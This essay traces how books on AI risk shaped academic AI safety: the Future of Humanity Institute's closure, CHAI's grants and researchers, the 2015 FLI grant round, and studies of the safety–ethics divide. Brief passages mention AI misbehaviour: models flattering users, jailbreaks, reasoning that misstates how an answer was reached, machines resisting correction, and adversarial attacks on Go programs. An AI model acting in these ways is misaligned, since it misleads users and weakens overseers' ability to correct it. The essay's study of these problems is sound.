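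Donors had other reasons to take an interest in AI in those years, so a rise in funding after a book does not prove that the book caused it. But if Oxford's REF case study is right that *Superintelligence* helped to convince Open Philanthropy's chief executive, this is one of the better documented effects of the five books.

With the money, the institute grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. In 2017 Allan Dafoe started a group on AI governance, which became the institute's largest team. In 2018 the institute began a two-year programme for young researchers and scholarships for doctoral students across Oxford, including some in computer science and engineering. According to Sandberg, the institute had plenty of job applicants, but he and his colleagues often found the applicants' interests too narrow.

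The institute's place in the Faculty of Philosophy limited its influence on academic AI. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to make a senior appointment from another discipline. The institute could pay for a computer science student's doctorate but could hardly hire a computer science professor to supervise it. Its staff began to publish regularly at AI conferences, partly because AI practitioners doubted there was any real science in AI safety.

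### Why Oxford closed it

In its closing notice, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the university's Faculty of Philosophy. According to Sandberg, the faculty stopped the institute from raising money or hiring in 2020, and many researchers left as a result. In 2021 the governance team left the university to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

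Sandberg describes the institute's "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One administrator invented a joke unit of work, the Oxford, equal to reading and writing 308 emails. Getting one small grant into the institute's account took that many, even after both the funder and the university had approved it. Much of the £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy, then the largest donation in the faculty's history, was never spent.

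Oxford said much less in public. It said that it regularly reviews how best to organise its research and had decided to close the institute after such a review. That doesn't explain why the faculty imposed the freeze.

Sandberg, who warns readers that his history is not unbiased, concedes some criticisms the faculty might have made. He and his colleagues put too little effort into university politics, and several times they seriously misjudged how other parts of Oxford would react to what they said. They also kept an informal structure for too long as the institute grew. They hired people on contracts of two or three years, extended only about 30% of them, and gave little weight to academic credentials. The philosophy faculty may have tired of the paperwork for dozens of short contracts, many for people who weren't philosophers.

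Neither side said the institute had run out of money or that its ideas about AI were wrong, so the closure is poor evidence of what academics thought of *Superintelligence*. But a famous book and a record donation were evidently not enough to secure the institute's place in the university.

### CSER and the Future of Life Institute

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded CSER at Cambridge in 2012, two years before *Superintelligence* came out, to study existential risks of all kinds. None of the five authors was a founder. Sandberg calls CSER a sibling of Bostrom's Oxford institute. CSER's founding executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been an administrator at the Oxford institute, so the institute influenced Cambridge before Bostrom's book did.

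Tegmark and several others founded the Future of Life Institute as an independent nonprofit in early 2014, a few months before *Superintelligence* came out. Tegmark was already familiar with existential risk. In 2005, he and Bostrom had published a paper on how to put an upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the planet. This limit is hard to estimate because people can only observe a planet that has survived.

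The Future of Life Institute has influenced academic AI mainly by funding research and organising meetings. It was already using Musk's $10 million to fund safety research two years before *Life 3.0* appeared. Tegmark ends the book with the institute's story, so readers who joined the field because of that chapter were responding to an organisation that already existed.

### The founding of the Berkeley centre

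Russell's centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), opened on 29 August 2016, the date of its announcement, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Most of its money came from one five-year grant of $5,555,550, detailed in Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. Its focus was value alignment, according to Conn's *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016).

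Before Open Philanthropy's grant, Russell had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the American military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. He had committed most of it, or soon would, and Open Philanthropy understood that he wouldn't announce a new centre without a lot more. He estimated that the centre could spend up to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year. Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7–10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy set the size of its grant without waiting for the result.

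Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it thought a well-funded centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build a career in it, and would help establish the subject as part of machine learning. Its staff also knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused than the centre's founder on the risks that worried them, and they thought he had a good reputation throughout the field. They gave a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of their technical advisers would think its reputation reasonably good.

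Russell's reputation at that point rested on his research and textbook, since *Human Compatible* was three years away. *Superintelligence* may have contributed indirectly to the funding of Russell's centre by helping to persuade Open Philanthropy's chief executive.

The funder and the centres also had people in common. Dewey, whom Bostrom's institute had hired in 2012, later evaluated a $705,000 Open Philanthropy grant for work with CHAI. Nick Beckstead, who handled the renewal of CHAI's main grant, had written a report on technological risks with Bostrom and Ord in 2014. Because of these ties, the grants are weak evidence that anyone outside a fairly small circle had accepted the books' argument, though they may still have been wise.

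The people Russell recruited are better evidence. His seven fellow investigators were two other Berkeley computer scientists, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan; a psychologist, Tom Griffiths; and four computer scientists at Cornell and Michigan. Most were established researchers who had no need to join an eccentric cause, although a share of a large grant may also have attracted them.

### Its research

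By September 2020 CHAI had 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 25 doctoral students and a staff of five, according to *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020). Its central project is to replace the standard model with assistance games, which most of its early papers develop.

Rohin Shah and four colleagues continued work on the problem of the cleaning robot and the vase. They showed that a machine can learn something about people's preferences from the state of a room, without watching anyone. If a vase is standing unbroken in the middle of a busy room, the robot can infer that people have been taking care to walk round it, because otherwise someone would probably have knocked it over. The designer doesn't have to list the vase or add a general penalty for changing things. But the robot needs to know how the room would probably look if people hadn't cared, which is much harder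 to work out in a real house than in a simulation.

Another project concerns machines that serve more than one person. Nishant Desai, Andrew Critch and Russell studied what happens when the owners of a machine disagree about facts as well as about what they want. As an illustration, suppose Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that a market will rise and Bob thinks there is a 20% chance. They could agree to give each other's preferences equal weight whatever happens. But both would prefer to give more weight to whoever predicts better. If the market rises, Alice's preferences get a weight of 0.8 and Bob's get 0.2, and if it falls the weights are reversed. By her own estimate, Alice can expect an average weight of

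0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

which is better than the 0.5 she would get from an equal split. Bob's calculation also comes to 0.68. Both are happy to sign, although they can't both be right. Russell hopes that agreements like this could make it easier to share control of a powerful AI system than to race for it. One awkward consequence is that a person who turns out to be badly wrong about the world loses most of her say in what the machine does.

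Some of CHAI's best-known results have little to do with assistance games, and an engineer could find them alarming without accepting the arguments in *Human Compatible*. Adam Gleave and others showed that AI agents that seem robust in ordinary tests can fail badly against an opponent trained to exploit them. In *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (Russell, 2023), Russell describes how researchers later beat superhuman Go programs with what he calls a silly strategy that no human would fall for.

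The 2020 report describes what CHAI had not achieved. The basic version of the model assumes that people's preferences stay the same, so a machine built on it might change them. Russell also thought most AI researchers were unlikely to abandon the standard model without "convincing evidence that the new model can replace it in practice". He suggested trying the new model in recommender systems and personal assistants. Before anyone had produced that evidence, ChatGPT drew the field's attention to language models, whose developers can't explain how they work.

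### Money and applicants after *Human Compatible*

Russell wrote *Human Compatible* partly to raise public awareness. According to the 2020 report, he also wanted to make AI safety central to AI's intellectual tradition and begin converting the field to a new way of thinking. Christian had been affiliated with the centre since early 2017 and regularly attended its seminars. Russell and two of his students gave him detailed technical comments on the manuscript of *The Alignment Problem*.

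The centre's largest grant came after Russell's book. In January 2021, fifteen months after publication, Open Philanthropy renewed its support. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists the amount as $11,955,246 over five years, more than double the first grant, though Open Philanthropy revised the figure in 2024. It said the money would let CHAI expand its research and student training, and did not mention the book. The first grant was due to run out in 2021, so a decision at about that time was likely even without the book.

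CHAI also remained heavily dependent on one funder. According to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, by June 2022 Open Philanthropy had given it over $17.1 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund nearly $780,000, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $120,000. Open Philanthropy supplied about 95% of the money from these three. CHAI held its first government-funded workshop only in October 2022.

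By 2020 the committee that admits doctoral students to Berkeley's AI laboratory had noticed more applicants mentioning CHAI, and that autumn a record six new students joined the centre. These applicants may well have read *Human Compatible*, but mentioning the centre doesn't show that they had. CHAI had also been publishing papers for four years, and applications to study AI were rising everywhere, which could help explain the increase.

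Attendance at CHAI's annual workshop grew from 30 in 2017 to 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, with no obvious jump after *Human Compatible* came out between the last two workshops. Attendance had grown by a larger percentage the year before, and the pandemic moved the 2020 workshop online, which made it easier to attend. Just over half of the participants in 2020 said they had made significant changes to their work because of the workshop. Earlier participants had recommended most of them, so this is weak evidence about researchers in general.

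### Where its researchers went

CHAI trains researchers who can go on to teach and supervise others. Its 2020 and 2023 progress reports and *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) name 12 people and the posts they took up. All had been doctoral students except Karthika Mohan, who had been a postdoctoral researcher.

| Destination | People |
|---|---|
| University faculty | Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Karthika Mohan (Oregon State), Andrea Bajcsy (Carnegie Mellon) |
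| Postdoctoral research | Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Cornell Tech), Vael Gates (Stanford), Paria Rashidinejad (Berkeley) |
| AI laboratory | Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis (both DeepMind) |
| Safety research organisation | Adam Gleave (FAR.ai) |
| Self-driving car company | Thanard Kurutach (Cruise) |

This is an impressive record for a centre that opened in 2016, but Russell and his staff presumably had donors in mind when they chose whom to mention. They also define the group generously. Sadigh, for example, did her doctorate in another Berkeley laboratory and came into contact with CHAI by working with Dragan.

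Hadfield-Menell's appointment is the strongest sign of acceptance, because professors have much more at stake in choosing a colleague than organisers have in giving a workshop a room for a day. As far as Russell and his staff knew, he was the first person a major university had hired as a faculty member after a job talk about misalignment and the new model. The professors may have hired him for his mathematics rather than his worries about superhuman machines, but at least the subject didn't put them off.

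It is less clear how many of the others work on the books' problem. Russell counted 33 of the 44 papers Sadigh had written since July 2016, and 12 of Fisac's 21, as directly related to CHAI's goals. Many of Sadigh's are about robots and self-driving cars that infer what people want. In one, she and her colleagues found that a robot works with people more safely and efficiently if it allows for the way they misjudge risks. This helps with a known weakness of the off-switch result, which is that Harriet makes mistakes, but it would be worth doing even without any concern about superintelligence.

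*Human Compatible* can't have drawn these people into the field. A Berkeley doctorate usually takes five years or more, so all 11 doctoral students had almost certainly started before the book came out in October 2019. Fisac became interested through a course that Russell and Dragan taught in spring 2016. Shah had been studying programming languages and switched to AI safety in 2017. Some of them may have read *Superintelligence* first, but according to the progress reports, it was courses, seminars and collaborators that drew them in. The first students Russell's book could have brought to Berkeley arrived in 2020 and would have finished in about 2025.

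CHAI is still open. CHAI's *Our People* includes a Berkeley computer scientist, Emma Pierson, who planned to take doctoral students in autumn 2025.

### The Leverhulme Centre and newer organisations

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence also opened in 2016, with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust. Cambridge leads it, with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley as partners. Its researchers include philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists. Bostrom's institute and Russell's group both took part, and the $1.5 million Russell received from the trust was probably Berkeley's share. *Superintelligence* had been out for more than a year when the trust made the grant, so the book could have helped win it. But Cambridge already had CSER, whose founder, Price, became the new centre's first director. Cambridge has since combined the two centres in an Institute for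 Technology and Humanity, and Oxford has closed Bostrom's institute.

The authors have also led several organisations that started after their books came out. In 2021 Russell became the first director of a Berkeley centre for public discussion of ethics and science. The Kavli Foundation funds the centre, which started with AI, neuroscience and gene editing. Russell is also president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Bostrom now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit he founded outside the university system.

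*Human Compatible* probably helped Russell get these positions, since it made him one of the best-known people writing about AI risk. But he had already co-written the standard textbook and was already running a research centre. In 2021 he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, which CHAI says reached tens of millions of people, probably far more than have read his book.

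## Did the books decide which research groups took up alignment?

Most of the people Russell gathered at Berkeley worked on robots or on learning from behaviour. Alignment spread just as unevenly through the rest of academic AI, where by 2020 a few subfields had made it part of their work and others had barely studied it.

The books might explain this pattern. They determined which groups took up alignment only if the researchers who did the work learned of the value misalignment argument from the books and would not have done the work otherwise. Groups that the books didn't reach would also have to have stayed out.

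### Which subfields had taken it up by 2020

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning and human–robot interaction had to change their work the least to take up alignment. An engineer who wants a robot to hand someone a cup at the right moment already has to work out what the person wants, and the assistance game is a more general version of this problem.

Reinforcement learning was also close to alignment, since its researchers write reward functions and watch agents exploit them. But many of them worked on safety before they worried about human values. *AI Safety for Everyone*, the 2025 review by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, notes that early work on safer agents mostly addressed technical problems within reinforcement learning, and that more recent studies explicitly try to match a machine's rewards to human goals.

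Robustness researchers produced much work that counts as AI safety, but most of it would make sense to someone who had never heard of superintelligence. The same was largely true of interpretability. Researchers had been developing ways to explain neural networks since the rise of deep learning, well before "mechanistic interpretability" became a fashionable name for some of this work.

Language researchers had mostly not worked on alignment. None of the main safety workshops of 2015–2020 took place at a language-processing conference, and Christiano and colleagues first used video games and simulated robots to test learning from human preferences.

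Fairness researchers, who study how AI systems treat different groups of people, had their own community. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, started in 2018. So did AIES, where fairness researchers presented alongside people working on value alignment.

Philosophers were probably the most comfortable with the books' argument, which is unsurprising because two of the five authors are philosophers. They wrote about which values a machine should have and the possible dangers of general AI, but few of them could train an AI system to test their ideas.

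### The 2015 grant round

The list of winners from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant competition is a rare record of who was willing to work on AI safety within a year of *Superintelligence*. The call for proposals covered computer security, formal methods, economics, law and philosophy as well as AI, and described this range as "a significant expansion in the definition of the field". The institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) states that about 300 researchers requested a total of $105 million. The institute announced 37 winners on 1 July.

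The report puts the total at $7.1 million, but the grants it lists add up to $6.7 million. Besides the money for Bostrom's centre, four grants paid for conferences and education. The other 32, worth $4.8 million, went to research projects. The table sorts these projects by subfield, based on their titles and the summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. A few could fit in more than one row.

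| Subfield | Grants | Total | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and security of machine learning | 6 | $1,060,000 | Thomas Dietterich (Oregon State), Percy Liang (Stanford) |
| Learning what people want | 5 | $740,000 | Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Owain Evans (Oxford) |
| Ethical rules for planning and group decisions | 3 | $675,000 | Vincent Conitzer (Duke), Francesca Rossi (Padua) |
| Self-improving, brain-like or superintelligent systems | 3 | $545,000 | Benja Fallenstein (MIRI), Bas Steunebrink (IDSIA) |
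| Law, policy, economics and professional ethics | 4 | $455,000 | Heather Roff (Denver), Michael Wooldridge (Oxford) |
| Systems of several agents | 3 | $450,000 | David Parkes (Harvard), Michael Wellman (Michigan) |
| Formal verification | 3 | $338,000 | André Platzer (Carnegie Mellon), Alex Aiken (Stanford) |
| Forecasting and strategy | 4 | $294,000 | Katja Grace (MIRI), Seth Baum (Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs) |
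| Explanation | 1 | $200,000 | Manuela Veloso (Carnegie Mellon) |

Only two of the 32 titles mention superintelligence. Those two projects, Fallenstein's and Baum's, got $350,000 between them, about 7% of the project money.

Some of the others worked on smaller versions of much the same problem. Daniel Weld at the University of Washington wanted planning software that could tell good side effects of its actions from bad ones, a year before *Concrete Problems* illustrated bad side effects with a robot knocking over a vase. Long Ouyang of Theiss Research studied software that writes programs from a user's description of what they should do. Asked for a word that starts with the letter *a*, such software might return just "a", which satisfies the request but is useless to the user. Bostrom's paperclip machine has the same fault on a larger scale, but a programmer could want to fix it without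 having read Bostrom.

No title mentions fairness or bias, and no project is mainly about language processing. That matches the pattern in 2020, but a list of winners also reflects the tastes of the people who picked them. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems* the following year, was on the review panel and advised Open Philanthropy, which contributed $1,186,000. He argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy thinks all ten would probably have been eliminated without him, so his support may have decided about a ninth of the grants. Without the names of the roughly 260 unsuccessful applicants, it is impossible to say whether fairness researchers were rejected or never applied.

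### Studies of the field's social structure

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine its online forums and career advice, its forecasting, its research papers and its prize competitions. They trace its founding ideas to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. They also stress the role of funding, including grants from the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, financed until its bankruptcy in 2022.

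Ahmed and colleagues open their study with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student organisation to discuss the ethics of technology with like-minded people. She reads books like Bostrom's *Superintelligence* only after the group introduces her to them, and she later builds language models at a company. The researchers deliberately describe only the community she joins and leave out parallel ones, so their study can't show what share of alignment researchers came through that community.

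*AI Safety for Everyone* studies papers instead of people. In November 2023 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two databases for work on AI with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following references from 11 influential ones, and kept 383. They sorted those 383 into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails because its training data was mislabelled. The least common, "undesirable behavior", includes the papers on machines that resist correction and on existential risk.

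They conclude that safety research is much broader than the problem in the books and continues an older engineering tradition. Their method partly guarantees this result, because searching for "robust" finds papers on robustness. They also left out most preprints and all of the web forums where alignment researchers often publish first. Still, they found hundreds of papers, few of which depend on anything Bostrom wrote.

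*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, maps who writes papers with whom. They took 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Each paper gets a score of

safety keywords / (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

so a paper that matches three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. A score of 1 means pure safety and 0 means pure ethics. Anything in between is mixed, and the same goes for authors.

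Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations are within safety or within ethics, rather than between the two. If specialists chose each other at random, the figure would be about half, so the divide is real. But the 83.1% seems to leave out mixed authors, who have used the vocabulary of both fields, because it fits exactly with the separate figures of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics if one counts only collaborations between specialists. Mixed authors make up 51% of the 4,564 researchers in the network, all of whom have at least two papers on these subjects.

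Roytburg and Miller's claim that the camps depend on a handful of connecting people is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. Most of this concentration is therefore probably a general feature of co-authorship. The better evidence is that the chains are longer than expected by chance. Five steps connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels.

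None of this shows whether the books caused the split. The data start in 2020, when at least three of the five books had already been out for months or years, and there is no earlier network to compare with it.

### Had the researchers met the argument?

The people at the core of alignment had obviously come across the argument. The institute based its 2015 grant programme on the *Research Priorities* agenda, which sets out the danger of a wrong objective, so applicants had good reason to read it. Outside that core, few researchers were entirely unaware of AI safety. In the 2019 survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, only 3% of machine learning researchers said they were not at all familiar with it, though 15% said they were very familiar.

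However, researchers could encounter an argument without acting on it. When Open Philanthropy reviewed the grants a year and a half into the projects, it had become more worried about proposals that "nominally address" safety while the researchers continue work they would have done anyway. Professors who did this would have read the agenda mainly to learn which terms to use in their applications.

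This first condition therefore holds for alignment in the narrow sense but not for AI safety as a whole, because so many people worked on robustness or verification for reasons unrelated to the argument.

### Did they meet it in the books?

*Superintelligence* was the only one of the five books in print when applicants wrote their proposals, so the other four can't have influenced the 2015 round. Several winners didn't need Bostrom's book to convince them. Russell was already convinced by 2013, and MIRI had been making the case for years. Open Philanthropy counted eight grants to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, where the argument was familiar. At least five winners besides Bostrom had been at the Puerto Rico meeting in January and could have heard the argument from him in person.

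Personal contact is also prominent in later accounts. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor was struck by how much people's stories of entering the field depended on direct encouragement, often at a workshop or another event. This agrees with what CHAI's former students have said about courses and collaborators, and with Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, in which respondents gave writings a small share of the credit.

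It is plausible that people in these networks learned the argument from the books, and that far fewer eminent researchers would have flown to Puerto Rico without a bestseller on the subject. In that case, *Superintelligence* would have influenced the invitations, but the guests would still have been persuaded, if at all, by each other.

### Would they have done the work anyway?

The best available evidence is again Open Philanthropy's review, because its staff tried to guess what would have happened without the grants. Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, thought four of the projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. The staff thought nine others were promising and probably would not have happened otherwise. They thought the eight effective altruist recipients and at least some of the six policy and strategy projects were somewhat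 likely to have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that these are guesses and that it had not evaluated the projects in depth.

Even the nine projects needed money, which isn't the same as needing a book, unless Bostrom's helped persuade Musk to give most of it.

The grants were small, though. Many paid about $60,000 a year for three years, which Open Philanthropy noted was less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. That is too little to redirect a laboratory, but enough for a professor to try a safety problem close to their existing work. The titles suggest that many winners chose such problems. Platzer proposed faster verification of physical systems that use AI, Benjamin Rubinstein proposed security tests for machine learning, and Bart Selman proposed to draw insights about AI from computational complexity.

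Technical fit is a better explanation than persuasion for which research groups took up alignment. A researcher looking for a new application of her technique would propose it as the solution to alignment. Becoming convinced that machines with wrong objectives threaten humanity would give her no particular reason to think the solution was a technique she already knew.

The grant round may still have changed what researchers could do later. The institute credited it with 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees organised or took part in. Russell also got similar language into a call for proposals from the National Science Foundation, whose programme director had contacted him partly because of the institute's open letter. Once public agencies fund safety research, young researchers can enter the field without any contact with Bostrom or a donor who has read his work.

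A much better test would compare the 37 winners with the applicants who narrowly missed out, counting how many in each group were working on safety five years later. If the two numbers were similar, the money made little difference, and so did any book that influenced research groups through it.

### Did the groups the books missed stay out?

If the books decided which groups took up alignment, the subfields that took it up should be the ones the books reached. The table gives a rough sorting of the subfields.

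| | Worked on alignment or wider AI safety by 2020 | Mostly did not |
|---|---|---|
| The books' argument had reached them | Inverse reinforcement learning, parts of reinforcement learning, some philosophers | LeCun and other informed sceptics, probably many fairness researchers |
| Little sign that it had | Much of robustness and verification | Most of language processing |

Two of the four cells contradict the claim. Counting only alignment, and not the rest of AI safety, would empty the lower left cell by excluding the robustness researchers. The upper right cell would still contradict the claim, though, and the claim would be less interesting, because most of the people left would be those whose technical work already dealt with human preferences.

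Later work on language models counts against the idea that the books decided which groups took up alignment. Language processing had at first seemed to be the best evidence for it, because the books had little visible effect there and few people took up alignment. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers. The risks it identifies in the safety papers include several problems with language models, such as flattery of users, "jailbreaks" that get round a model's restrictions, and reasoning that doesn't match how a model reached its answer. Researchers took up these problems once the models existed, without needing another book like *Superintelligence*. A language researcher whose chatbot agrees with everything its users say can see for herself that its objective is wrong.

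The rise of language models may have had more influence than the books on which groups work on alignment today. It turned language processing from one of the subfields least involved in alignment into one of the most relevant to it, and it gave companies a commercial reason to make their systems do what users want.

### Did the books keep fairness researchers away?

Some critics think the books influenced who took part mainly by putting people off. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument" that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and publicity away from harm AI is already doing, especially to marginalised people. They cite Timnit Gebru, a well-known critic of effective altruism's influence on AI safety. A fairness researcher who holds this view would be unlikely to submit work to a workshop on value alignment. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh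 similarly warn that tying safety to existential risk may exclude people who care about safety for other reasons.

The name of the field also matters. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. On that view, someone who stops a hiring program from rejecting women is doing AI safety. They argue that this is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field. A fairness researcher who felt that "safety" did not include her work may therefore have been right about how the field used the word.

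Fairness research had its own origins. It drew on critical theory, the social study of science and applied ethics, and it addressed real cases, such as face recognition systems that performed worse on darker-skinned women. Its researchers did not need Bostrom's influence to start a separate conference. They also disagreed with alignment researchers about why systems do harm. Alignment researchers look for a badly specified objective, while fairness researchers ask who chose the objective and whose history is in the data.

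Some of the distance also came from safety researchers. Engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model, an objection Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. That objection would have kept some safety researchers away from fairness even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

The five books differ in their framing. Christian begins with biased résumé filters and bail decisions, so a fairness researcher who opened *The Alignment Problem* would have found her own subject in the early chapters. The Future of Life Institute also played down killer robots when it promoted its 2015 grants. In *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Tegmark said the trouble with the Terminator scenario was that "it distracts from the real issues", which is nearly the critics' complaint.

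The two fields have since moved closer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two literatures' titles and abstracts grew more similar over time, mostly because safety papers came to resemble ethics papers. Both groups now worry about unreliable benchmarks, opaque models and weak governance. The recent part of the trend may be less meaningful, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that AI writing tools could be making everyone's abstracts sound alike. They also counted every AIES paper as ethics, including those on value alignment, which makes the comparison less clear.

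The existential-risk framing probably widened an existing divide between fairness and safety researchers. Nobody seems to have asked a large sample of fairness researchers why they stayed out of alignment, so this judgement rests on what a few prominent critics have said. It would be easy to test by inviting FAccT authors to a safety workshop, mentioning existential risk in only half the invitations, and comparing the replies.

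### Where alignment sits in universities now

Some alignment research happens in universities in 2025–2026, but much of it happens elsewhere. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew on a list of the main groups in the field to collect safety papers. By a rough count, 11 of the 34 entries are in universities or closely attached to them, about 16 are nonprofits and five are companies. The university groups include CHAI, the Safe Robotics Lab at Princeton, the Mila institute in Montreal and groups at Tsinghua University in Beijing. One of the 11, Bostrom's institute, has closed. The list doesn't show how many people work in each group, and a company's safety team may be far bigger than a professor's laboratory.

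Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside academia, and may have given up some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. Alignment research also moved away from universities because of cost. Less than a decade ago, a university group could train a language model on a handful of processors, but the models that alignment researchers most want to study now need more than that.

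AI safety also still has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, whereas ethics researchers have had two since 2018. A doctoral student with an alignment paper therefore usually has to compete for a place at a general machine learning conference or submit to a workshop.

Professors apply for alignment funding when it is available. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, received more than 800 proposals for the first round of its Alignment Project and funded 60, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. The winners at Stanford include Ben Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, professors of management science and engineering, and John Duchi, who works in statistics and electrical engineering.
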